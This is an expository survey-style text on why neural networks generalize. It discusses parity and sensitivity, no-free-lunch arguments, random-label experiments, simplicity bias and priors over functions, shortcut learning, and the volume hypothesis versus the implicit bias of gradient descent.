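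Bai and colleagues found that the small transformer that learned four-digit multiplication from intermediate steps that were gradually removed used its first layer to store products of pairs of digits and its second to collect the ones it needed. The version trained only on answers levelled off at about 81 percent of individual digits correct, even when they trained it for 60 passes through the data instead of 13. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single row, which puts numbers that belong together far apart. When the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

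### Functions that depend on every bit

Transformers also have trouble learning the parity of all the bits in a string, although there is no hidden group of bits to find. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one item at a time, can learn this function. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes it, but training rarely finds one that works on long strings.

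Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the problem to *average sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped on their own, averaged over all inputs. For a string of n bits, average sensitivity is n for parity, around √n for majority (whether more than half of the bits are 1), and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

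A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. If it spreads the weight evenly over n bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. In parity, flipping any bit must reverse the output, so the network has to amplify that tiny change enormously, using either large weights or layer normalization, which rescales its internal values. The more it amplifies, the more easily a small error in the parameters ruins the result. Hahn and Rofin proved that on long enough inputs, even a minute random change to the parameters of a transformer that computes parity will, on average, change its output substantially. Parameter settings that compute parity exist, but they are isolated and the loss rises steeply around them, so gradient descent struggles to find them.

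In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, the sides of the loss minimum got steadily steeper for parity as the strings got longer. For majority and copying the first bit, the sides were orders of magnitude less steep and hardly changed. When the transformer instead wrote down the running parity after every bit, the sides stayed shallow even at about 300 bits, because each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to compute parity by writing out such steps.

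The theorem describes the shape of the loss in the limit of very long inputs, not the path that training takes. It also covers only encoders, which read the whole input at once, while most language models are decoders, which read from left to right. Training can succeed on short strings, as it did in dozens of Hahn and Rofin's runs on 25-bit parity.

### When more parameters help

Networks are often easier to train when they have more units than they need to represent the function. The three-unit network for parity is about as small as possible, and it is awkward to train. Barak and colleagues found that networks with only as many hidden units as hidden bits needed at least 16 examples per step to learn reliably, while wider ones could learn with one.

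One reason is that each extra unit is another guess at which inputs matter. Suppose the answer depends on three of 50 inputs, and each hidden unit starts with connections to three inputs chosen at random. The chance that a particular unit has the right three is 1 in 19,600. A network with ten hidden units almost certainly contains no such unit, but a network with 60,000 has about a 95 percent chance of containing one. Training then only has to strengthen a unit that is already there. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version for units that start with more or fewer connections. In their experiments, wider networks learned hidden parities from fewer examples. Width and sparse starting connections also improved results on 16 practical classification tasks with data in tables.

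They also worked out how far this can go. Up to logarithmic factors, and if the slopes may contain errors as large as the sample size allows, success requires at least

parameters × steps × examples ≥ ½ × candidates × chance of success

A learner can therefore make up for a shortage of examples with a larger network or more steps, but the product of examples, parameters and steps has to grow with the number of candidates. For the parity of 100 bits out of 200, there are about 9 × 10^58 candidates. A network with a trillion parameters and a trillion examples would still need more than 10^34 steps for an even chance of success. Gaussian elimination would need a little over 200 examples to find the same parity.

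Even for small parities, the benefit of width can level off. When Barak and colleagues trained networks on a constant supply of new examples of a parity of three bits out of 40, widening the networks shortened training up to a certain width but made little difference beyond it. Extra units add more guesses, but each unit still has to amplify its signal through the same slow process.

### Why the worst case need not decide

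Parity is hard for gradient descent, but some training problems appear to be hard for every method, even when the network has very few parameters. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof about a network of three threshold units, two of them hidden. They showed that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether any setting of this network fits a given set of examples. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For a single threshold unit, the same question has a fast solution.

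This result concerns the hardest possible sets of examples and requires a perfect fit by one particular small network. Allowing a larger network can remove the difficulty. With one hidden unit for every example whose answer is yes, the lookup table described earlier fits any consistent set of yes/no examples, and we can write down its weights directly. (It would answer no to every new input, so it solves the fitting problem but not the learning problem.)

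Cryptography provides examples of learning failures that a larger network can't fix. A cipher with a fixed secret key is quick to compute, so a network of moderate size can represent it. But if the cipher is secure, no fast method can learn to predict its output from examples, because doing so would break the cipher.

Practical networks can represent some functions they can't feasibly learn, such as parities and ciphers. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) conclude that no explanation of why training works can apply to every function a network can represent, so it must involve something special about the functions people want. They also question the common idea that training fails by getting stuck in a *local minimum*, a setting of the weights that is better than everything nearby but not the best overall. They studied a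 simplified type of network that can represent every parity, and proved that it has no bad local minima among settings whose weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. But it does have extremely flat regions. Near a half-learned parity of n bits, a move of size ε lowers the loss by at most about ε^(n/2), so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

The first example becomes easier to learn if the answer is the majority of three hidden bits out of 50 instead of their parity. There are still 19,600 candidates and 14 bits of information to learn, but each of the three right bits now matches the answer on 75 percent of inputs, while every other bit matches it on 50 percent. A few hundred examples are therefore enough to identify the right bits one at a time, with 50 comparisons instead of 19,600. Because the candidates are now correlated with one another, the bound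 that showed the slopes were uninformative no longer applies, and a guess with some of the right bits scores better than a guess with none.

It is often hard to tell in advance whether a network can learn a practical task directly or needs supervision of the steps. Wies and colleagues describe it as still unclear which tasks belong to each group.

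## Inductive bias, or which of the fitting functions training picks

Once a network fits all its training examples, they can't narrow the choice of function any further. In the running example, training on 64 labelled inputs ends at one of the 2^64 functions that fit them. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner favour some of those functions over others. A threshold unit has a strong bias because it can't compute most functions. The network in the running example can express almost every function, so its bias must come from training that reaches some functions more often than others.

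### No free lunch

Suppose a learner with no bias picks one of the 2^64 fitting functions uniformly at random. For any unseen input, we can sort these functions into pairs that differ only in their output for that input, so exactly half output yes and the learner has a 50 percent chance of being right. On average it gets 32 of the 64 unseen inputs right, the same as flipping a coin for each. More examples wouldn't improve its accuracy on unseen inputs, because even after 127 labelled inputs, two functions still fit, and they give different outputs for the one input that is left.

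The same pairing applies to every other learner, whatever method it uses. Suppose the target (the function that produced the labels) is equally likely to be any of the 2^64 functions. Whatever the learner predicts for an unseen input, half of the possible targets agree with it, so its average score over all targets is also exactly 50 percent. This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, of the kind David Wolpert published in 1996. A learner that beats chance on some targets has to do worse than chance on others.

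Under the theorem's premise, all targets are equally likely, so a typical target looks like 128 coin flips. There are fewer than 2^108 descriptions shorter than 108 bits, so fewer than one in a million of the 2^128 functions have a description that short. If real problems were like this, there would be hardly any patterns to learn.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems are much more likely to produce data with short descriptions. They show that networks designed for one domain, such as images, can compress datasets from seemingly unrelated domains. Since no method can compress more than a tiny share of uniformly random datasets, these datasets are very unlikely to have come from the uniform distribution that the no free lunch theorem assumes. A learner with a suitable bias can do well on most problems people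 care about and do worse on targets that look like noise.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether image classifiers generalize because they lack the capacity to memorize. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 training images. They trained several networks on the correct labels, then trained the same designs on random labels with the same settings. The table gives the percentage of images each network got right when trained without the usual techniques for discouraging memorization.

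| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training images | Real labels: new images | Random labels: training images | Random labels: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
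| fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With random labels, every network learned nearly all the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Training took longer than with real labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fit images made of random noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fit all of them, and the error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fit 95 percent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

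A network that could memorize 50,000 random labels still got 86 percent of new images right when the labels were real. The number of parameters, the set of possible functions, the VC dimension and the training method were the same in both cases, so none of these can explain the difference on its own. This capacity to memorize isn't unusual. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the parameters in the smallest network in the table.

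The experiment with random labels shows that training can reach more than a small part of what a network can represent, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If training could reach only a small set of functions, most random labellings would have no match in that set, and the training error on random labels would have been high.

Since then, many theorists have looked for a preference among the functions that fit. Wilson's polynomial with a penalty on its higher powers is one example. Mikhail Belkin proposed that successful learners pick the smoothest function that fits the data, for some suitable measure of smoothness. On this view, a larger network can generalize better than a smaller one because its larger set of functions may include a smoother one that fits.

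Networks that fit random labels can also learn properties of the images themselves, so they do more than fill in a lookup table. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on new images with either real or random labels. The first stage sometimes helped with the second because of the image properties the networks had learned. Under other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialized.

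### The prior over functions

A network may favour some functions even before training. The *prior over functions*, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f. Imagine a learner that keeps drawing random settings until one fits all the examples. It would pick each fitting function with a probability proportional to P(f). (Whether gradient descent behaves like this learner is a separate question.)

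Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this prior for the running example. They drew up to 10^10 random settings and counted how often each function came up. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact, some functions came up again and again, and their probabilities closely followed a curve known as Zipf's law:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N)

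Here N is the number of functions, 2^128, and r is a function's rank when we sort the functions from most to least common. The formula has no adjustable constants. Since ln N is about 88.7, the most common function should have a probability of about 1.1 percent, and the tenth most common about 0.11 percent. The probability falls by a factor of 3.4 × 10^38 from the first rank to the last, which is why Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that it spans 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10^10 parameter settings can directly show only about ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest are extrapolated. The curve hardly changed when they drew the parameters from other distributions.

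The common functions were all simple. The standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A table of 128 noes has a very short program, while a table of coin flips usually has none much shorter than the table itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated pieces. They treated the table as a string of 128 bits, counted the distinct pieces needed to build it, and multiplied that count by 7 bits. The result depends on the order of the inputs in the table, which is not part of the function, but other measures of complexity gave similar results.

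Valle Pérez and colleagues compared their measurements with a general bound on how often a random input to a process can produce a given output. In this case the input is a setting and the output is a function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the estimated complexity of f. The constant a determines how quickly the maximum probability falls as complexity rises. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves that maximum. The constant b raises or lowers the maximum for all functions. Both constants depend on the network but not on f.

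The idea behind the bound is that a common output always has a short description. At most 1,024 functions can have a probability of 1/1,024 or more. To specify one of them, we can describe the network and then give the function's place in the list of functions sorted by probability, which takes about ten bits. In general, this takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits plus the description of the network. The shortest description can't be longer than that, so

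K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + b

where b is roughly the length of the network's description. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1.

The bound is informative only if describing the network takes far fewer bits than describing a typical function, and there are many more settings than functions. The rule that turns settings into functions must also be nonlinear and must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, which look complex but have short programs. The proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large. A table of 128 bits is small by that standard, so the good fit in the running example is mainly an empirical finding.

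The bound also sets only a maximum, so a prior that gave every function the same probability would satisfy it, and it can't prove that networks have any bias. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, pointed this out and proved that the bias exists in a simple case. Take a threshold unit with seven yes/no inputs, no bias parameter, and random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Of the 128 possible input combinations, the number for which it outputs yes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. Only one function outputs no for every combination, so it has a probability of 1/128, compared with 2^−128 if all 2^128 functions were equally likely. The many functions that output yes for exactly 64 combinations together have a probability of 1/128.

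### Two networks with the same counts

A biased prior does not by itself prove that networks generalize because of the bias. To test that, we need to change the bias while keeping the architecture the same. This is hard with ReLU networks, whose prior barely depends on the spread of the random weights. Mingard and colleagues therefore used tanh units in their 2025 experiments. The output of a tanh unit follows a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. In a deep network of these units, a wide spread of weights makes small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so random weights produce more irregular functions.

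The two networks are the ones described earlier, with 15,121 parameters each. On simple targets, the wide-spread network, whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 8, generalized much worse than the narrow-spread network, whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1. From 1,000 random starts on each target, the narrow-spread network most often ended at a function simpler than the target, while the wide-spread network typically ended at a more complex one.

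The wide-spread network had a strong simplicity bias too. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as an average function. That was still not enough, because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones. Each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), then

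Pr(complexity K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−K) = 1

The number of functions grows with complexity at the same rate as each function's probability falls, so every level of complexity is equally likely. Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat distribution for the narrow-spread network. If the bias were slightly weaker, with each function's probability proportional to 2^(−0.8K), the total probability of each level would grow as 2^(0.2K). A random setting would then be about 65,000 times as likely to produce a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20.

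A rough calculation shows how much the flat distribution helps. If the target has complexity 20 and there are 128 equally likely complexity levels, the target's prior probability is about 2^(−20)/128, or 2^(−27). A function unrelated to the target matches all 64 labels with probability 2^(−64), so the unrelated functions that fit have a combined prior probability of about 2^(−64). The target is therefore about 2^37 (more than 100 billion) times as likely as all of them together. Functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs may also fit, but a learner that ends at one of these makes few errors. For a learner with no bias, the target is one of 2^64 equally likely functions that fit the labels.

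Another of their experiments tested whether having more functions available increases error. With 100 labelled inputs, they set a maximum complexity and discarded any function above it. A learner that picked at random among the remaining functions that fit had the lowest error when the maximum equalled the target's complexity, and its error grew linearly as they raised the maximum. The narrow-spread network's error hardly changed. It could reach many functions more complex than the target, but because of its bias it rarely learned one.

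Fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern, making more errors on new images when their starting weights were more widely spread. These networks are too large for the full calculation, so Mingard and colleagues rely here on the similarity to the small case.

### Complex targets and shortcuts

A simplicity bias helps only if the right function is simple. If the target in the rough calculation has complexity 100 instead of 20, its prior probability falls to about 2^(−107), and the unrelated functions that fit are about nine trillion times as likely as the target. This is consistent with both networks' poor results on very complex targets. With the handwritten digits, the narrow-spread network's advantage similarly shrank as Mingard and colleagues randomized a quarter and then half of the training labels.

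A function with a short description can still be hard for a network to learn. The parity of all the bits in a string takes one sentence to describe, but transformers have trouble learning it. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore only an approximate guide to which functions networks learn easily.

Simplicity bias does the most harm when the data contain a *shortcut*, a simple rule that works on the training examples but isn't the one people wanted. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each input combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, always a 0 with a car in one class and a 1 with a truck in the other. Either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not affect their answers. Larger networks, regularization,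 adversarial training and combining several networks did not change this.

Language models have also used shortcuts. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which McCoy and colleagues tested whether BERT, an early transformer, could tell if one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on surface clues, such as whether the two sentences contained the same words. A rule like that would treat "the doctor paid the actor" as implying "the actor paid the doctor".

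Which clue a network uses depends on more than simplicity. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarizes research in which the choice depended on both how reliably a clue indicates the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. A network can therefore use an easier clue even if it is somewhat less reliable.

More data can sometimes remove a shortcut. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels in two parts:

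total length = length of the rule + length of the labels, given the rule

Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right on 95 percent of examples, while the intended rule takes 200 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description only after about 660 examples. In tests on partly artificial data, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data in the order this theory predicts.

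More data can rule out a shortcut only if the shortcut makes mistakes on that data. In the experiment with digits and photographs it never did, so more examples of the same kind could not rule it out. More data can even do harm. Kasetty and colleagues also identify cases in which a complex but unreliable clue saves more description length than it adds only when there are many examples, so limiting the data protects against learning it.

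*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes a bias against simple solutions to hard problems. If engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a trivial solution that seems to work is probably a shortcut. One way to apply this is to train a small network first. If it succeeds on a task that should be too hard for it, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

### Whether simplicity is an explanation

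Sterkenburg and colleagues object that much of the recent literature is too quick to conclude that networks generalize because they prefer simple functions. Theorems in classical theory connect generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, where a class is simple, roughly, if it can fit few arbitrary labellings. The newer accounts concern the simplicity of the individual function that training picks. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions, and argue that using the word "simplicity" for both makes the two claims look more alike than they are.

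How simple a single function is depends on the language used to describe it. We could invent a programming language in which one particular table of coin flips has a one-letter name. Changing the language changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference matters little for a function that takes a million bits to describe, but can matter a great deal for a 128-bit table.

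The objection is fair against any claim that simple functions generalize better in general, because by the no-free-lunch theorem a preference for them gains nothing on average if all targets are equally likely. But the experiments with two networks support a narrower claim, that a network generalizes well when the functions it favours match the target. Whether they match depends on the data as well as the network. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data usually have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss other possibilities, including that the way people collect and organize data makes simple patterns easier to find. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks suits image classification but is less suited to tasks such as learning from tables.

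### Small weights and short programs

Another possible bias is towards small weights. Many training methods include *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Even without it, gradient descent sometimes favours small weights. Zhang and colleagues showed this for linear models, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs. When many settings of the weights fit the data, SGD starting from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

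A smaller weight norm doesn't always mean fewer errors. A linear method fit the MNIST training digits exactly with a norm of about 220 and got 1.2 percent of new digits wrong. After a standard transformation of the images, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6 percent. The size of the weights depends on how the inputs are represented, so comparing norms across representations can be misleading.

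Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a precise connection between small weights and short programs for one type of network. For squared weights, the theorem is

min Σ (θᵢ/δ)² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The left side is the smallest sum of squared weights of any network that computes f, where the θᵢ are the weights and δ is the gap between the values a weight can take. The sign ~ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If the approximation were already accurate for a program of a million bits, the smallest network would have a sum of about 50,000, equivalent to 50,000 weights of size δ and the rest zero.

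The proof converts networks into programs and back. A list of the nonzero weights is enough to turn a network into a program. Each value takes only a few bits because the precision is fixed, but each position takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the number of nonzero weights. In the other direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of which weights are zero and adds a small fixed circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program. The formula contains a logarithm because the positions carry most of the information in both directions.

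The theorem assumes a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly, with a memory that grows at each step, so that it is Turing-complete. Ordinary transformers that run once through a fixed number of layers don't meet this condition. Under this assumption, and with the right amount of weight decay for the task, the weights with the lowest combined loss and weight penalty compress the data almost as well as the best possible program. The result applies only to those optimal weights. No training method can always find the smallest weights for a given function, because it could then be used to compute ever-larger lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, which is impossible.

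Musat also examined whether random weights favour short programs in these looped networks, as they appear to favour simple functions in ordinary ones, but the partial results were negative. If the weights are independent draws from the same distribution, then as the network grows, either the chance of getting a network with a small norm shrinks to zero, or almost every network runs without ever producing any output. The theorem about the smallest weights therefore doesn't explain the prior that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured, and Musat leaves open what gradient descent does in these networks.

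## Where the inductive bias comes from

Many functions fit the training examples, and training tends to end at one that generalizes. There are two main explanations. According to the *volume hypothesis*, most of the parameter settings that fit the data produce functions that generalize, so almost any search that finds a fit will find a good one. The other explanation is that gradient descent itself tends towards such functions. Researchers call this tendency its *implicit bias* because nobody writes it into the loss.

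"Volume" here means a share of the space of settings, or the probability that a random draw lands in that share. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) contains an early version of the volume hypothesis, attributing generalization to the large regions of settings around good solutions. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko object that volume can't be the most basic explanation, because whether a function generalizes depends on the new inputs as well as on the network and the training data. They regard the large volume of good functions as a consequence of simplicity bias.

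Separating two groups of points with a straight line is a simple example of implicit bias. If one line can separate them, many slightly different lines usually can, and some pass very close to a point. The usual classification loss is lower for more confident right answers, so it keeps falling after every point is on the right side. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent then gradually turns the line towards the one with the largest *margin*, the distance to the nearest point. A line with a large margin is less likely to misclassify a new point that lies close to an old one. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a widespread belief that biases like this are a key reason why networks generalize, but adds that the theory is still limited.

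### Guess and check

We can test how much gradient descent contributes by training the same network without it. The learner from the previous section does this by drawing random settings until one fits all the examples, a method researchers call *guess and check*. If it generalizes as well as gradient descent, volume is enough to explain generalization, and if it does worse, the difference measures what gradient descent adds.

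The method is extremely slow. Coin flips match 32 yes/no labels about once in 4.3 billion tries, and each additional example doubles the number of tries needed. Random networks can do better than coin flips, but researchers have still had to use tiny training sets.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested guess and check on a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters. The network had to distinguish two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, given 2 to 32 training examples. A network of this size can fit all its training examples and still misclassify 10,000 test images, but guess and check reached a test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

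This result depended on comparing only networks with similar losses, after rescaling their weights. In slides for a talk titled *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do much better, since most networks found by guess and check had higher losses. They also tried larger training sets with other methods that don't use slopes, such as changing one parameter at a time, and accuracy was again similar to SGD's. As they note, these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis, because a search that improves on its best setting so far doesn't draw networks at random.

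Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang and colleagues had used starting weights that were too large, drawing each one uniformly between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients are almost zero as soon as the network's answers are right. SGD then practically stops before widening the margin.

Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, all of which correctly classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, the SGD networks got 83.6 percent of new images right on average, and the guess and check networks got 82.8 percent. With properly scaled starting weights, the SGD average rose to 96.3 percent. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a whole layer of this network changes the size of the network's outputs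 but not its answers. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from settings that guess and check had found, it almost always improved accuracy on new images, even though those settings already had zero training error. At least with so few examples, the best functions occupy only a small part of the settings that fit the training images, but SGD still finds them.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison on three kinds of networks, with at most 32 training examples. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, but width made almost no difference to guess and check. Widening a network greatly increases the number of possible settings, but the share that fit the examples stayed the same. Adding layers made guess and check generalize worse, while SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They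 don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

### What theory adds

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler problem called matrix factorization. The network reconstructs a table of numbers from limited measurements by multiplying several matrices of adjustable numbers. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than chance, and that it improves as the network gets deeper.

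The behaviour of random matrices makes both results plausible. In a very wide network, each entry of the table is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become practically independent, so knowing some of them gives almost no information about the rest. Multiplying many random matrices of moderate size tends to produce a table whose rows are nearly multiples of a single row, which helps if the true table has a similarly simple structure.

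Depth therefore helped guess-and-check in this problem but hurt it in Peleg and Hein's experiments, so whether an architecture's bias helps depends on the task. In those experiments, random deep networks were less likely to fit the images at all, which Peleg and Hein interpret as a sign that depth made the functions more complex.

Other theorems give volume more support. Suppose a network ten units wide can explain the data, and we use one that is equally deep but 1,000 units wide. We can embed the small network in the large one by giving ten units in each layer the small network's weights. We then set every weight from the other 990 units into those ten, or into the output, to zero. The remaining weights, about 99 percent of the total, can have any values, because the other units can't affect the output. A huge number of the large network's weight settings therefore compute any given function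 that the small network can compute.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, credit Buzaglo and colleagues with using this idea in 2024 for weights that can take only a limited set of values. Madhow and Wang extended it to continuous weights, which almost never equal exactly zero, by showing that the small network can tolerate small errors. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random fitting setting of a network of width W and depth D has, with high probability, an error rate of at most about

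w d W D / n

on new inputs, where n is the number of examples. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and constants. The larger network has roughly W²D parameters, so doubling its width quadruples the number of parameters but only doubles the bound.

Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong and there are enough examples, the bound is roughly W times that share, again up to logarithmic factors. Even ignoring those factors, the bound is vacuous for a network 1,000 units wide if one label in 1,000 or more is wrong. The theorems prove that random settings that fit the data can generalize, but not that they generalize as well as the settings gradient descent finds.

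### More examples

Guess and check can't handle hundreds of examples in ten classes, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko estimated the volumes another way. They used three convolutional networks with 75,958, 76,282 and 151,862 weights, with every weight limited to +1 or −1. For each pair of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, they wanted g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that produce those accuracies. The smallest network has 2^75,958 settings, far too many to check one by one.

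They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy. It changes a few weights at a time and moves from a setting with accuracies (A, Q) to one with accuracies (A′, Q′) with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

where g is the current estimate. After each step, the algorithm raises the estimate for the pair it is at, which makes that pair less likely in future. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers. It then repeats the process with smaller adjustments. The longest run took 645 hours.

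The table gives results for the smallest network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The third column shows the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training example, which is roughly what guess and check would achieve.

| Images | Training examples | Random fitting setting (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
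| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |

For all three networks, the gap was much smaller with 600 examples than with 30, but it didn't always shrink steadily. For the deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6. With more data, the settings that fit the training examples also had more similar test accuracy.

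Pakman and colleagues see this as a way to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used much larger training sets. In many of Yang and colleagues' tests, the most common fitting settings generalized as well as SGD's or better, although in one case this advantage disappeared in wide enough networks. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) also reported that typical fitting settings of a small network had much higher test accuracy than normally trained ones.

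The shrinking gap in errors between random settings and gradient descent is weaker evidence for the volume explanation than it seems, because both methods improve with more data and so have less room to differ. For the smallest network on MNIST, random settings that fit the training data made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, it shrank from 1.7 times to 1.4. Each weight in these networks could take only two values, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks.

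### Tiny volumes and successful training

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the *local volume* of trained networks. They started from the trained weights and moved in a straight line until the network's predictions had changed by a small fixed amount. Repeating this in many directions outlines a neighbourhood of weights that give almost identical behaviour. The local volume is the probability that weights drawn at random from the starting distribution fall in this neighbourhood. For language models, this probability is extremely small.

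For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, this estimated probability is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). That is even smaller than the chance of picking one particular setting uniformly at random from all those possible at 32 bits per parameter, which is about 1 in 10^(3 × 10^8). This is possible because the starting distribution makes large weights extremely rare. The method also tends to underestimate volumes, since random directions usually miss the few in which the neighbourhood extends furthest. The figure covers only one neighbourhood, and distant settings may behave just as well.

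People trained this model successfully all the same. A random draw has to get every parameter right at once, but gradient descent can improve all of them a little at every step. Suppose the loss is

L(θ) = ½ Σ (θᵢ − tᵢ)²

where tᵢ is the best value for parameter i, and every parameter starts within a distance of 1 from its best value. With a step size of 0.5, each step halves every distance, so after seven steps all the parameters are within 0.01 of their best values. This takes seven steps whether there are ten parameters or 31 million. If random draws are uniform over the same range, the chance that one gets all 31 million parameters within 0.01 is 1 in 10^(6.2 × 10^7). The loss of a real network is not a simple bowl like this, and for a hidden parity it is almost flat. But how long training takes depends on the slopes, and the volume of the target region alone doesn't determine them.

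Volume can still influence which solution training finds, because that depends on the ratio between volumes. If good solutions have a probability of 10^(−1,000,000) and bad ones 10^(−1,000,100), random guessing will practically never find either. But a method that reaches low-loss regions in proportion to their volume would find a good solution 10^100 times as often as a bad one. In Scherlis and Belrose's account, the optimizer lowers the loss and the architecture makes simple functions abundant. They doubt that real training samples parameter settings that fit the data exactly in proportion to their starting probability, but find it more plausible that this holds roughly between regions, though not within each one.

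To test whether local volume is connected with generalization, they trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version with an extra loss term that encouraged it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fit the normal training images, but the poisoned version generalized worse and ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the other's only around step 30,000, when the network began to overfit. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but it doesn't prove that the difference in volume caused the difference in generalization.

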